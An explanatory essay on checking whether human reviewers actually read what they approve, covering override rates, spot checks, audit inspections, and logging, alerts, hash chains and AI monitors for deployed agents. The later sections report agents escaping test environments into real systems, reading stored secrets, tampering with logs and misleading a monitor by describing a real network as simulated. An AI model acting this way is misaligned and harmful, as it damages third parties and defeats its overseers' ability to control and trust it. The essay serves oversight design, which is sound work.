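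This calculation assumes that she made no mistaken overrides. An officer who read everything and wrongly changed one correct decision in a thousand would make about two such overrides, so both of hers could be mistakes, and the city should look at them. The calculation also assumes that she is as likely to read wrong decisions as right ones. If she reads only the applications that the software marks as uncertain, where errors are probably more common, she has read even less than the formula gives. Finally, it assumes that the errors are unrelated. If 60 of the 80 came from one badly designed form, an officer who didn't understand the form would miss all 60, and the 16% limit would be too low.

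Uncertainty about the error rate matters less in this example. If the experienced staff found 20 errors in 500 applications, the true rate could plausibly be between 2.6% and 6.1%. Even at 2.6%, an attentive officer would make about 26 overrides, and the upper limit on the share read would rise only to about 24%.

The least certain number is usually d, the share of errors the officer would find if she read carefully. If d were only 5%, the city should expect four overrides, and two would not be surprising. The city would still have a serious problem, but telling her to read more would not solve it. A supervised test can help estimate d, as it can with planted cases.

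A low override rate is not evidence of neglect when the software is accurate. If it got only 0.1% of the decisions wrong, there would be about two errors, and an officer who finds half of all errors would miss both a quarter of the time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* takes the stricter view that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing. That is reasonable only when there are enough errors. Zero overrides are strong evidence against full reading only if an attentive officer would be expected to make at least three overrides, which would take 6,000 decisions at this error rate.

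If a manager sees two overrides and responds by requiring 40, the override rate will no longer show whether the officer reads the decisions. She could meet this 2% quota by rejecting 40 decisions at random without reading any, and about 38 of them would have been correct. A quota also does more harm as the software improves. With an error rate of 1%, an attentive officer would find about ten errors and then have to reject 30 correct decisions to reach 40.

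The city could instead count only the overrides that a second person confirms. This would be harder to cheat, but the officer could still stop reading once she had found enough errors.

### Repeating the review

An override rate describes a whole batch of decisions. To check individual decisions, the city can order a second review, in which someone else judges the same output without knowing the first result. The city will usually have time to do this only as a spot check, on a few items that the first reviewer can't predict.

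The city should choose files for spot checks at random after the officer has finished. If a supervisor picks the files that look odd, he will probably find more errors, but he can't use them to estimate the overall error rate. If he always takes every tenth file, the officer may learn to read only those files carefully. Checking only her overrides would be even worse, because it would miss the errors she approved. The city can check large payments more often than small ones, as long as it adjusts for this when it calculates the overall rate.

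The first result is hard to hide, because the officer's notes, a coloured status label or the order of the files can all reveal what she decided. The city should also hide the software's recommendation. Otherwise two people who both follow the software will agree even when it is wrong.

High agreement can also be an illusion. Suppose an officer approves 1,000 decisions without reading them, and a second reviewer flags 50. They agree on 950 decisions, or 95%. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

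κ = (A − X) ÷ (1 − X)

A is the share of decisions on which the reviewers agree, and X is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each flags something. Because the officer approves everything, X is also 95%, so kappa is zero.

A second officer flags 50 decisions, and 15 of them are among the 50 that the second reviewer flagged. The officer and the reviewer agree on only 93% of the decisions, less than before, but chance agreement is now 90.5%, so kappa is about 0.26. This officer has evidently read at least some of the decisions, because chance would have produced only two or three shared flags.

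Kappa does not show which reviewer is right, so a third person should settle disagreements. It also does not detect errors that both reviewers missed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated. People with similar training tend to make similar mistakes on hard problems.

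If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors, more than 4% (20% of 20%) can get past both, because some errors are harder to catch than others. Suppose half of the errors are easy and each reviewer misses 5% of those, while the other half are hard and each misses 35%. Each reviewer still misses 20% overall, but more than 6% of errors get past both.

As with a planted case, an officer who approved a file containing an error may have missed the error or never read the file. If the access log doesn't show which, the city can sort the errors by difficulty. If attentive officers find 90% of obvious errors and 30% of subtle ones, an officer who reads half of her files should find about 45% and 15%. One who reads everything but lacks training might find 80% of the obvious errors and hardly any subtle ones. Missing many obvious errors is therefore a better sign of unread files than missing subtle ones.

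### How financial auditors test a manager's review

Financial auditors often have to judge reviews they did not see. Managers at a large company might compare each month's spending with the budget and investigate any big differences. If this works, it can catch errors in the accounts, so auditors who assess the company's internal controls may want to rely on it. The easiest evidence for the company to provide is a signed report.

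The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the US. According to the PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), checking that someone signed off a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the review is effective. Auditors also cannot infer that the review is effective from finding no errors in the accounts, since there may have been none for it to catch.

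Auditors first have to consider whether the review could catch an important error if the manager did it properly. If she investigates only differences above $500,000, she could follow her instructions perfectly and never look into a $300,000 error that would matter to investors. Her report may also be too general. If one branch's revenue is $1 million too high and another's is $1 million too low, the company's total will look normal. Auditors also consider whether she has the competence and authority for the job, does it often enough, and works from complete and accurate figures.

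Auditors then test what the reviewer did on selected occasions. In an example from the PCAOB, a company has four branches, and each branch's controller compares monthly expenses with the previous year and the forecast, investigates differences above a set threshold and discusses them with the chief financial officer. The auditor obtains the information the controller used, repeats the analysis and compares the results. The auditor also finds out how the controller investigated the differences, inspects what the chief financial officer received, observes some of their meetings or reads summaries of them, and checks whether anyone corrected the problems.

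This is much stronger evidence than a signature. If the auditor finds seven differences above the threshold and the controller's file lists five, the controller has to explain the other two. If the file contains a question to the branch, a reply and a corrected entry, somebody almost certainly read the figures. A month without large differences is less informative, so the auditor should include some months that he knows had something to investigate.

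Auditors don't always evaluate how a company's reviewers did their reviews. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) reports serious deficiencies in 8 of 64 KPMG audits. In three of them, KPMG chose to test a company's review but did not evaluate the specific steps the reviewers took. At one company, someone compared the costs of long-lived assets with the budget, and KPMG did not evaluate how that person investigated the differences. The PCAOB (2026) found the same problem in two audits by PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), where the companies' staff had reviewed forecasts of oil and gas production and of revenue growth.

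These findings show only that the auditors lacked enough evidence that the companies' reviews worked, not that the reviews were careless. A fourth KPMG audit involved a simpler problem. A financial company had planned for independent staff to check the risk ratings of a sample of loans from particular lending units, but the staff had not finished checking all of the units, and KPMG did not take this into account. Comparing the plan with a list of completed reviews would have revealed the gap, much as counting entries would have exposed Centeno at Canaccord.

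The KPMG figures also show why random selection matters. The PCAOB chose 48 of the 64 audits because they seemed risky and 12 at random, while a special team chose the other four. All eight deficient audits came from the risky group, so the overall rate of one in eight can't be applied to all KPMG audits. None of the 12 random audits had a serious deficiency, but a sample that small would still produce that result 5% of the time if the true rate were about 22%.

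### How much checking is enough

Spot checks can also give people a reason to read. Suppose a reviewer saves b minutes by skipping an item. The chance of a spot check on that item is p, the chance that the check detects the skipping is q, and the penalty is worth F minutes to her. If she cares only about her time and the penalty, she will read the item when

pqF ≥ b

Suppose reading an item takes 5 minutes, a check detects skipping 80% of the time, and the penalty is a week's unpaid suspension, or 2,400 working minutes. Then p must be at least 5 ÷ (0.8 × 2,400), or about 0.26%. For a reviewer with 50 items a day, that is about one check every eight working days. With no penalty, the left side is zero, so no rate of checking is enough. The Los Angeles jails came close to this, because discipline was mild and audits passed inadequate checks.

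The formula makes deterrence look easier than it usually is, partly because q depends on the kind of check. A question about the item's contents might expose a reviewer who hadn't read it 80% of the time. A second review can expose that reviewer only if the item contains an error. If 4% of items contain errors and the second reviewer finds 80% of those errors, q is only 0.032 and p has to be about 6.5%.

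A second review can also catch honest reviewers. If someone who reads attentively misses half of the errors, she faces half of the risk that a colleague who skips everything does. Reading therefore protects her less than the formula assumes. If q₀ is the chance that a check wrongly counts against someone who did read the item, the condition becomes

p(q − q₀)F ≥ b

If q₀ is 0.016, p must be about 13%. At that rate the employer would suspend conscientious people for ordinary mistakes, which is a good reason not to treat a missed error as proof that the reviewer didn't read the item.

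How often the employer checks the results also matters. If it checks only every two weeks and imposes at most one suspension, a reviewer who skips all 500 items saves 2,500 minutes and loses at most 2,400, so even certain detection would not deter her. Frequent small penalties may work better than a rare large one, and managers are probably more willing to impose them.

The economist Gary Becker made the classic case for this kind of reasoning in his 1968 work on crime. In *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, Belot and Schröder (2013) tested something similar on 91 students hired to identify the value and origin of 780 euro coins in four boxes. Some students received €20 with no checks. The others knew that the researchers would check one box at random, and they were split into two groups. One group lost €1 if that box contained more than ten mistakes, and the other lost €15 if it contained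 more than two.

The €1 penalty brought no improvement, while the €15 penalty reduced mistakes by 40%. This is roughly what the condition predicts. The job took two to three hours, so €1 was worth only six to nine minutes of a student's time, and a student could easily save that much by working carelessly. But the €15 group also had a stricter limit on mistakes, so the larger penalty may not explain the whole difference.

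Checking also made students less punctual. The share who returned the coins late rose by 35% with either penalty, although nobody was monitoring punctuality. Belot and Schröder think the students were retaliating for being distrusted, in a way that did them little harm. More careful work seems an unlikely explanation, because lateness rose just as much in the group whose work did not improve. About 10% of the students stole coins, with or without checks. A reviewer who resents spot checks might similarly read every item but stop mentioning problems outside her own queue, which an employer would find much harder to measure.

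Penalties also have to be applied consistently. *Putting a Band-Aid on a corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2016) describes an experiment in India in which a non-governmental organisation recorded whether nurses were at work and the government took steps to punish the worst absentees. The scheme was very effective at first, but after a few months the local health administration began letting nurses claim more and more "exempt days". Within eighteen months the scheme had stopped working completely. The records still existed, but F had fallen towards zero. In the suspension example, if managers excused three offenders out of four, the employer would have to check four times as often.

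The scheme did not bring more patients to the clinics even while it was raising nurses' attendance, according to J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India*. Similarly, an employer could get people to read every alert without anyone acting on more of them.

A scheme for Indian teachers had better results. Duflo and Hanna report in *Monitoring Works* that schools monitored attendance every day with cameras and tied teachers' salaries to it. Absence fell by 21 percentage points compared with other schools, and children's test scores improved. The link to pay may have left less room for excuses. But a camera can show that a teacher came to school much more easily than a spot check can show that a reviewer read a file, so q was probably far higher than it would be in an office.

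The PCAOB's inspections are spot checks on auditors. The combined rate of serious deficiencies at the four largest firms fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calls the latest improvement remarkable.

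Inspections may have made the firms more careful, or the rate may have fallen because the inspectors chose easier audits or found fewer of the problems. The PCAOB cautions that its results are not necessarily comparable between years or firms, and there are no similar uninspected firms to compare these with. Inspections had evidently not deterred every poor audit at BDO, a smaller firm under the same regulator. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* gives BDO's rate as 34%, down from 60% the year before.

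### Proposed indicators of effective review

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* includes several of these measures in a list of seven conditions for effective human review, each with at least one indicator. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, so the evidence in the table comes from other sources.

| Condition | Proposed indicator | Evidence for the indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Catch rate on planted faults without AI assistance | Partly tested: airport screeners' catch rates predicted how well they found real items |
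| Time | Median review time compared with the time available; length of the queue | Case evidence only: review times exposed some of Centeno's false reviews but not others |
| Information | Missing fields in decision records | No test in the paper |
| Judgement before the machine's verdict | Share of decisions with a judgement recorded first; rate of disagreement with the machine | Research supports the practice, but does not test these indicators |
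| Vigilance | Catch rate over time; override rate compared with the machine's error rate | Catch rate partly tested, as above; no test of the override comparison in the paper |
| Organisational independence | Reporting lines; register of conflicts of interest | No test in the paper |
| Authority to halt the system | Time taken to halt it in exercises; log of drills | No test in the paper |

The airport evidence is encouraging, but screeners look for a fairly stable set of objects, so catch rates may be less predictive for people who review software. The indicators for information and independence are easy to audit, but a reviewer can fill in a complete decision record without reading the file.

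If reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the machine's, the machine influences them less, and the employer can compare the two judgements on every item, including those where the reviewer later agrees with the machine. The paper proposes an experiment to test whether reviewers miss more of the machine's errors when they see its verdict first.

Another of the paper's untested hypotheses is that, when a machine takes many actions, auditing a sample afterwards will catch more errors than asking a person to approve every action. This would be true only if approval had become very poor. If auditors examine 10% of the actions and find 90% of the errors in them, they catch 9% of all errors, so the person approving every action would have to catch less than 9% to do worse. Auditing could still do more good than that figure suggests if one error led the auditors to a fault that affected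 thousands of actions. But they would find it after the machine had acted, so the paper recommends this approach mainly for reversible actions.

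## Logs and alerts for deployed AI systems

Companies that run AI agents can record almost everything the agents do. A transcript lists each command an agent ran, the result, and usually the reasoning the model wrote. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, the developers of Claude and ChatGPT, discovered that records like these had contained signs of serious incidents for weeks or months. Nobody at Anthropic had read the relevant transcripts, while OpenAI staff had examined several warnings and let the activity continue. Both companies were testing their models' hacking skills at the time, but they keep similar records when agents do ordinary work.

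### Unread transcripts at Anthropic

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of a test environment and into another company's systems. Anthropic began reviewing its own tests two days later, and by the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet.

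The earliest of these incidents happened in April, so the evidence had been in the transcripts for about three months. Anthropic found it about a day after starting to look. Two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed anything either, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a likely reason for the delay. The company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most, software only reviewed a sample of the transcripts afterwards. A test could therefore leave a complete record that no person or program ever examined.

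It is less clear whether anyone was assigned to read the transcripts. Greg Casar, a US congressman, asked Anthropic in August whether anyone had noticed unusual activity before 23 July. In a second letter, Casar (2026) wrote that the company's reply had not addressed this. He also asked whether anyone had collected network logs and who was responsible for reviewing them. If nobody was responsible, the review failed because the records never reached a reviewer, not because a reviewer left them unread.

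The July review also missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August, in a set of transcripts that its first search had overlooked, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

### Examined alerts at OpenAI

OpenAI published a technical report on its incident in August 2026. The table lists the main warnings its staff received.

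| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Tests continued |
| 27 June | An alert about unusual network activity, which responders traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | An alert after a shared software service failed, and signs that agents had gained control of the service | Staff took the service offline and blocked the weaknesses they had found, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
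| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 UTC about unusual account activity | Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC |

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data were affected. OpenAI didn't find evidence that its models were involved until 20 July.

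Checking access logs or reading times would probably have revealed little wrong with how OpenAI handled the June and July alerts. People opened the alerts, investigated them, and correctly traced the first one to the test. They went wrong afterwards, in judging what the activity meant and whether to stop it. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the 5 July alert did not realise how significant the agents' messages were, although another team had seen such messages in May.

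The pattern is much easier to see now than it was then. The agents were acting outside the limits of the test, so tracing the activity to the test did not make it safe. But a responder who traces an alert to a test of hacking skills may reasonably feel reassured, because such a test is supposed to produce suspicious activity. OpenAI's account of 27 June includes the advice to continue but not the reasons for it, so an outsider cannot tell how carefully the staff considered whether the activity was safe.

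Anthropic could have found its incidents sooner by reading more transcripts. OpenAI's responders needed a better rule for what to do about an alert they had already read.

### Deadlines and automatic pauses

OpenAI has since expanded its use of AI monitors, which examine the reasoning and actions of other models. It aims to cover all work in which a model can use tools, and to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something concerning. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI expects on-call teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is a false positive.

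If staff had met both time limits on 19 July, they would have paused the tests by about 13:03. They began stopping the tests more than four and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets.

The new rule might have made a bigger difference on 27 June, when responders decided that the test did not need to stop. The alert was correct, and the new rule would have required them to pause the test unless they could show that the alert was false.

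A simple calculation supports pausing when in doubt. If a pause costs C, the incident it would prevent costs L, and the chance that the alert is real is p, pausing is worthwhile when

p > C ÷ L

If a pause costs £5,000 and an incident costs £10 million, staff should pause whenever the chance of a real incident is above one in 2,000, so even a responder who is 99% sure that an alert is harmless should pause.

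A responder who wants to avoid a pause can call the alert a false positive. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of its monitors' warnings about flawed training environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models, and those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning. Reviewing a random sample of dismissed alerts a second time would also help.

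OpenAI still relies on people to pause a test, but it is working on software that would end a test automatically if paged staff do not respond within a short time. If pressing "acknowledge" stops the countdown, an engineer could switch off this safeguard without reading the alert. It would be safer to stop the countdown only when someone records a decision and a reason.

Anthropic reversed the order for its own high-risk tests, with a new monitor that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and then alerts a human. If the human takes all night to respond, the company loses a night's testing, but the agent can't do anything in the meantime. Anthropic has asked outside testers to do something similar and extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most of its internal use of agents.

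Stopping an AI system before a person reviews the alert is practical only if the monitor raises few false alarms. Anthropic's standard filters for hacking requests would have flagged more than 40% of the steps in each of the first three incidents. But they would also interrupt almost any legitimate hacking test, so the company does not use them in those tests.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but staff also saw the June alert in time. To find out whether people now act on alerts, the company could plant test alerts without warning, including at night, and measure how long staff take to record a decision. OpenAI is adding automated "probers" that regularly test whether its controls work. These could run the drills if they test staff as well as software.

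The outside reviews published by early November 2026 do not appear to have tested whether people review the monitoring outputs they are required to review. METR spent six unpaid days at OpenAI and concentrated on what the agents did and why, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic is about how far AI is speeding up the company's research. It is separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* For that investigation, Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and let employees share confidential information. The investigation could explain why nobody found the incidents sooner, but only a continuing check can establish whether people will review future alerts.

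### What a review record should contain

No settled standard exists for monitoring AI systems after release, or for recording that a person reviewed the results. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on the subject in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) reports that best practices and common terms are still at an early stage. It sorts monitoring into six categories: the system's functioning, its infrastructure, its human users, security, legal compliance and wider effects on society.

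The NIST report defines monitoring as any kind of measurement, including data collection, so a company could monitor in all six ways without anyone reading the results. Rao and colleagues list the balance between automated and human-validated monitoring as an open question, and logging across distributed infrastructure as a challenge. An agent's work may pass through several companies' computers, so a reviewer who sees only one company's log may miss an important step.

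A good review record would let a stranger repeat the review and compare the results. Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds, and a second AI system flags suspicious ones for a person to review. The record of one review might look like this.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Item | Alert 0147, about conversation 88213 and two refunds of £240 |
| Systems in use | Refund agent, version of 12 October 2026; monitor, version 3.2, alert threshold 0.80 |
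| What was displayed | All 46 messages and the order history; monitor's opinion hidden until the first judgement |
| Reviewer | R-017, authorised to reverse refunds of up to £500 |
| Times | Raised 08:58:12; opened 09:04:30; first judgement 09:09:05; final judgement 09:11:40 |
| Judgement before seeing the monitor's opinion | Agent error: it refunded order 5512 twice |
| Monitor's opinion | Suspected fraud by the customer, score 0.91 |
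| Judgement after seeing it | Agent error, unchanged |
| Reason | The customer asked once; the payment system timed out and the agent sent the refund again |
| Action | Reversed the second refund at 09:13 (payment 7730); reported the fault to engineers (ticket 412) |

The item number lets a second reviewer find the same conversation. The versions matter because a later model may behave differently under the same name. *Beyond accuracy* describes an experiment that identified its model by the supplier's general name instead of a dated version. Some runs were repeated five months later, and the effects of the experiment's settings could not be separated from changes over time.

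The display field records what the reviewer was shown. Each run in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a reviewer might well see only a summary of such a transcript. If the record just said "transcript reviewed", a checker would wrongly conclude that she had read the full transcript.

If R-017 had switched from "agent error" to "fraud" after seeing the monitor's score, without giving a new reason, the shop would have grounds to suspect automation bias. A checker can use the recorded times to test whether she had long enough to read the conversation, and the reason she gave includes details she could hardly have known without reading it. The checker can also use the payment reference to confirm in a separate system that she reversed the refund.

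Software can fill in most of these fields. The reviewer only has to enter two judgements, her reason, and the action she took. If that takes too long, the organization could require a full record for every serious alert and for a random sample of the rest, chosen after the reviewer makes her first judgement.

### Reconciling the day's alerts

A perfect record of one review doesn't show whether anyone reviewed the other alerts. Shops compare the cash in the till with the day's sales, and a company can do much the same with its alerts. Once the deadline for all of Monday's alerts has passed, every alert should be in exactly one of three groups, so that

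raised = reviewed + escalated + expired

A reviewed alert is one that a reviewer judged and closed. An escalated alert is one that a reviewer passed to someone with more authority or knowledge, and an expired alert is one that reached its deadline without a decision.

Suppose the monitor raised 412 alerts on Monday. The review software lists 371 as reviewed, 22 as escalated and 16 as expired, for a total of 409. The 16 expired alerts are a known failure that a manager can deal with on Tuesday. The three missing alerts are more worrying, because they may never have reached anyone.

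The count of alerts raised has to come from the monitor itself. If the company counted the alerts in the reviewers' queue instead, any alert lost before reaching the queue would be missing from both the raised and reviewed counts, and the totals would still agree. The company should also match the alerts by serial number, since one lost alert and one duplicate would cancel out in the totals.

The company should reconcile escalated alerts separately at the next level. Otherwise a busy reviewer could clear her queue by passing everything to a manager who never looks at it. The company should also track the number of expired alerts. If it rises from 16 to 60 in a month, the reviewers probably have too much to read.

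This equation would not have helped Anthropic, because a transcript that nobody examines produces no alert, so the equation would still have balanced. The company would have needed to start earlier, by comparing the tests it ran with the transcripts it scanned. The list of tests should come from an independent source, such as records of computer time used. In July, this comparison would have shown how many transcripts the first search had left out. Anthropic could then have checked a sample of them for internet access.

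### Hash chains

A reviewer or manager may be tempted to alter the log after something goes wrong. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short code called a digest. Changing even one letter of the text almost certainly changes the digest, and with a good hash function there is no practical way to find two texts that have the same digest.

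In a hash chain, the program calculates each entry's digest from the entry and the digest before it:

dᵢ = H(dᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Here H is the hash function and dᵢ is the digest of entry i. As a toy example, suppose the three entries are 5, 8 and 3. The rule is to multiply the previous digest by 10, add the new entry, and keep the remainder after dividing by 97. Starting from zero, the digests are 5, 58 and 1. If someone later changes the 8 to a 9, the second digest becomes 59 and the third becomes 11. Anyone who recalculates the chain will see that the new digests don't match the stored ones. Real hash functions are chained in the same way, but they make it far harder to find a different entry that gives the same digest.

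Someone who controls the whole log can still change an entry and recalculate every digest after it. To guard against this, the company can send its latest digest to an outsider, such as an auditor, every hour or day. The digest reveals nothing useful about the entries, but it will not match a log that has been rewritten or had its most recent entries deleted.

Deposited digests can also expose some false entries, because they prove that an entry existed by a certain time. Centeno initialled a year of old reports in September 2021. If digests of those reports had been deposited in 2020, the initialled versions would not have matched them. If Noel had filled in an electronic round sheet at midnight, a digest deposited at 12:30 a.m. would have proved that the 2 a.m. round was already in the log.

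But if Noel had sat at her desk and clicked "round completed" at 2 a.m., the chain would have preserved the lie perfectly.

The same limit applies to entries from an AI system. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs, but none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors see. Yet noze reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. Both findings could be true if the logs accurately preserved false output.

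### Who should keep the log, and for how long

The reviewers, their managers and the AI system they monitor should be unable to change or delete log entries. Reviewers may want to hide a missed alert, and managers may want to hide having employed too few reviewers. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read secrets that included credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool, so keeping the only copy of a log where the monitored agents might reach it would be unwise. A company could have each system send entries to a separate store that accepts additions but no changes, and put a department such as internal audit in charge of it.

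Outsiders may still doubt a log that never leaves the company. Anthropic told Casar that its normal safeguards would have prevented the behaviour in the three incidents. He replied that nobody outside the company could evaluate this claim while it withheld the logs. But publishing all of them could expose the affected organisations. Anthropic has published one transcript and agreed to give METR access to the others.

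Giving an auditor access is a reasonable compromise, but the public then has to trust the auditor. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the company's many redactions in METR's November report make METR's work harder for others to check. An auditor who depends on a company's goodwill for future access may also hesitate to criticise it. If the company regularly deposited digests of its logs, the auditor could at least confirm that the company had not altered the logs before handing them over.

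Logs also have to be kept long enough for someone to discover that they matter. Anthropic found the January incident in August. If it had deleted its transcripts after six months, the minimum period for logs under the EU AI Act, the transcript of that incident would have been gone by the end of July. *Beyond accuracy* reports that the researcher's raw results were lost when somebody deleted the cloud environment that stored them, so only eight of the original 17 configurations still had all the data the analysis needed.

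Keeping everything forever would be expensive and would intrude on customers' and reviewers' privacy. A company could keep full transcripts for perhaps two years and the much smaller review records for longer. It should suspend deletion as soon as it suspects an incident.

A detailed review record also shows when the reviewer started work, how long she hesitated and how often she changed her mind. To protect her privacy, the company can replace her name with a code, such as "R-017", and have someone outside her management keep the list that links codes to names. Her manager would normally see only totals for the team, and a separate log would record anyone who looked up an individual. Reviewers should know what the company records and be able to correct mistakes by adding a new entry.

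Privacy law may require a company to delete personal details, which seems to conflict with keeping a log that nobody can change. The company can avoid the conflict by storing the details separately and putting only their digest in the chain. If it later deletes the details, the digest remains and the chain can still be verified. The company should add a long random number to the details before calculating the digest, and delete that number along with the details. Otherwise someone could recover a name by calculating the digest of every employee's name until one matched.

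### Triage by AI monitors

Large AI companies produce far more transcripts than people can read. In its second review, Anthropic had software search about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. This left 9.2 million, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. At ten minutes per transcript, reviewing them would have taken one person about 850 working years.

AI monitors are therefore unavoidable at this scale, but they can make the same mistake as the system they monitor. In one of the incidents, a model called Claude Mythos 5 was connected to the real internet, but its written reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated. When Anthropic later ran one of its after-the-fact monitors on the transcript, the monitor accepted this description and flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, so it would probably have missed the incident. It flagged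 about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed it only the inputs, actions and results.

If a company hid the reasoning from every monitor, the monitors could miss some harmful transcripts. In another incident, involving an unreleased research model, the monitor flagged the transcript only because the model's reasoning mentioned the harm. A company could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and send a transcript to a person if either version flags it.

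Small technical choices can also change how many outputs are sent to a person for review. *Beyond accuracy* tested eight configurations of one model on sorting parliamentary questions by topic, and counted how many answers fell below a fixed confidence score. With the same threshold, the share that would have gone to a human reviewer ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. For a company with 10,000 outputs a day, that would mean between 90 and 4,100 daily reviews, or between 4.5 and 205 hours of work at three minutes each. Part of the range may come from the experiment reading the scores before the model reached its final answer in some configurations. Even so, a company that changes its monitor's settings should check whether the number of alerts changes.

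Using several monitors helps less if they are variants of one model. All eight configurations assigned the same topic to about three-quarters of the questions, but human coders had chosen a different topic for 191 of those, roughly a fifth.

To estimate what the monitors miss, people have to read some of the items the monitors discarded. If they read 3,000 at random and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 discarded items contains a problem. That limit is useful for common faults, but Anthropic's first stage discarded roughly 472 million transcripts, and more than 400,000 of them could still contain problems.

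Random samples are unlikely to catch incidents as rare as Anthropic's. The four known incidents involved seven runs, and a random sample of one million of the 481 million transcripts would have had about a 1.5% chance of including any of those runs. It makes more sense to sample heavily from the riskiest work, such as hacking tests with weakened safeguards, and lightly from the rest.

A company can also check whether its monitors find incidents that it already knows about. Anthropic's second review found all four known incidents again, but with so few cases, this shows with 95% confidence only that the catch rate is at least about 47%. The staff who designed the review also knew what those incidents looked like, so planted cases that they have not seen would be a fairer test.

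The log should distinguish items that a model screened from items that a person reviewed. FINRA's rules let brokerage firms count both as reviewed, but if the log gives each a separate status, the daily totals show how many items people reviewed.

It is harder to prove that a reviewer made the judgement recorded under her name. An AI agent working in her web browser may be able to open an alert, write a plausible reason and click "close". The company can give AI systems their own accounts and require a person to touch a physical security key before closing a serious alert. This makes it difficult for an agent to act alone, but the reviewer could still copy a chatbot's answer and then touch the key, just as some ICML reviewers pasted text from language models into their reviews.

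The review record should include a field for any AI assistance, and the company should not punish reviewers for filling it in honestly. For a few alerts each month, a colleague could ask the reviewer to explain her decision in conversation, with only the original item in front of her. If she read the item, she should be able to point to the message that led to her decision.

### Proof drills

*Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, an essay by the technology manager Kostakis Bouzoukas in The Regulatory Review, proposes a test of whether an organisation's records are usable. An examiner picks one recent case that an AI system influenced, and the organisation must reconstruct what happened from its records within a time limit. Bouzoukas suggests starting with 72 hours and adjusting the limit according to the risk.

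The resulting file should let an independent reader follow the case from beginning to end. It has four parts. The first is a timestamped record of the input, the system's output, any human changes and the final action. The second identifies the model version, instructions and settings in use at the time, and who approved them. The third traces the information that shaped the outcome back to its sources. The fourth names the person responsible for review and describes the checks they made, how the system was performing at the time, and any later changes to the system.

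In the refund example, the shop could assemble most of this from the review record in an hour. For OpenAI's alert of 27 June, an examiner would want to know what the on-call staff saw on their screens, whether they knew what the other team had observed in May, and why they advised against stopping the test. The company would fail the drill if it could answer only by asking people what they remembered, even if they remembered correctly.

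When a drill fails, Bouzoukas says the organisation should assign someone to fix the gap and then repeat the test. He does not treat the failure as proof of wrongdoing. To keep the work manageable, he would limit drills to cases where a model's output changed something consequential, such as the priority of a complaint. Organisations could redact sensitive details or give the examiner controlled access to them.

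The proposal seems practical, but the essay reports no trial of it. An organisation that chooses the case itself can pick one with an unusually good file, so the examiner should choose at random from a pool that includes alerts staff dismissed or allowed to expire. One case is also a very small sample. If an organisation could not reconstruct 30% of its cases, a single drill would still succeed 70% of the time, while five drills would reveal at least one failure about 83% of the time.

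A drill also tests the records more than the review, since a careless reviewer can leave a complete file. The examiner can learn more by first removing the original decision from the file and giving it to a second reviewer. If the second reviewer cannot reach a decision, the file is missing something important. If she reaches a different decision, the examiner has a specific disagreement to discuss with the first reviewer.
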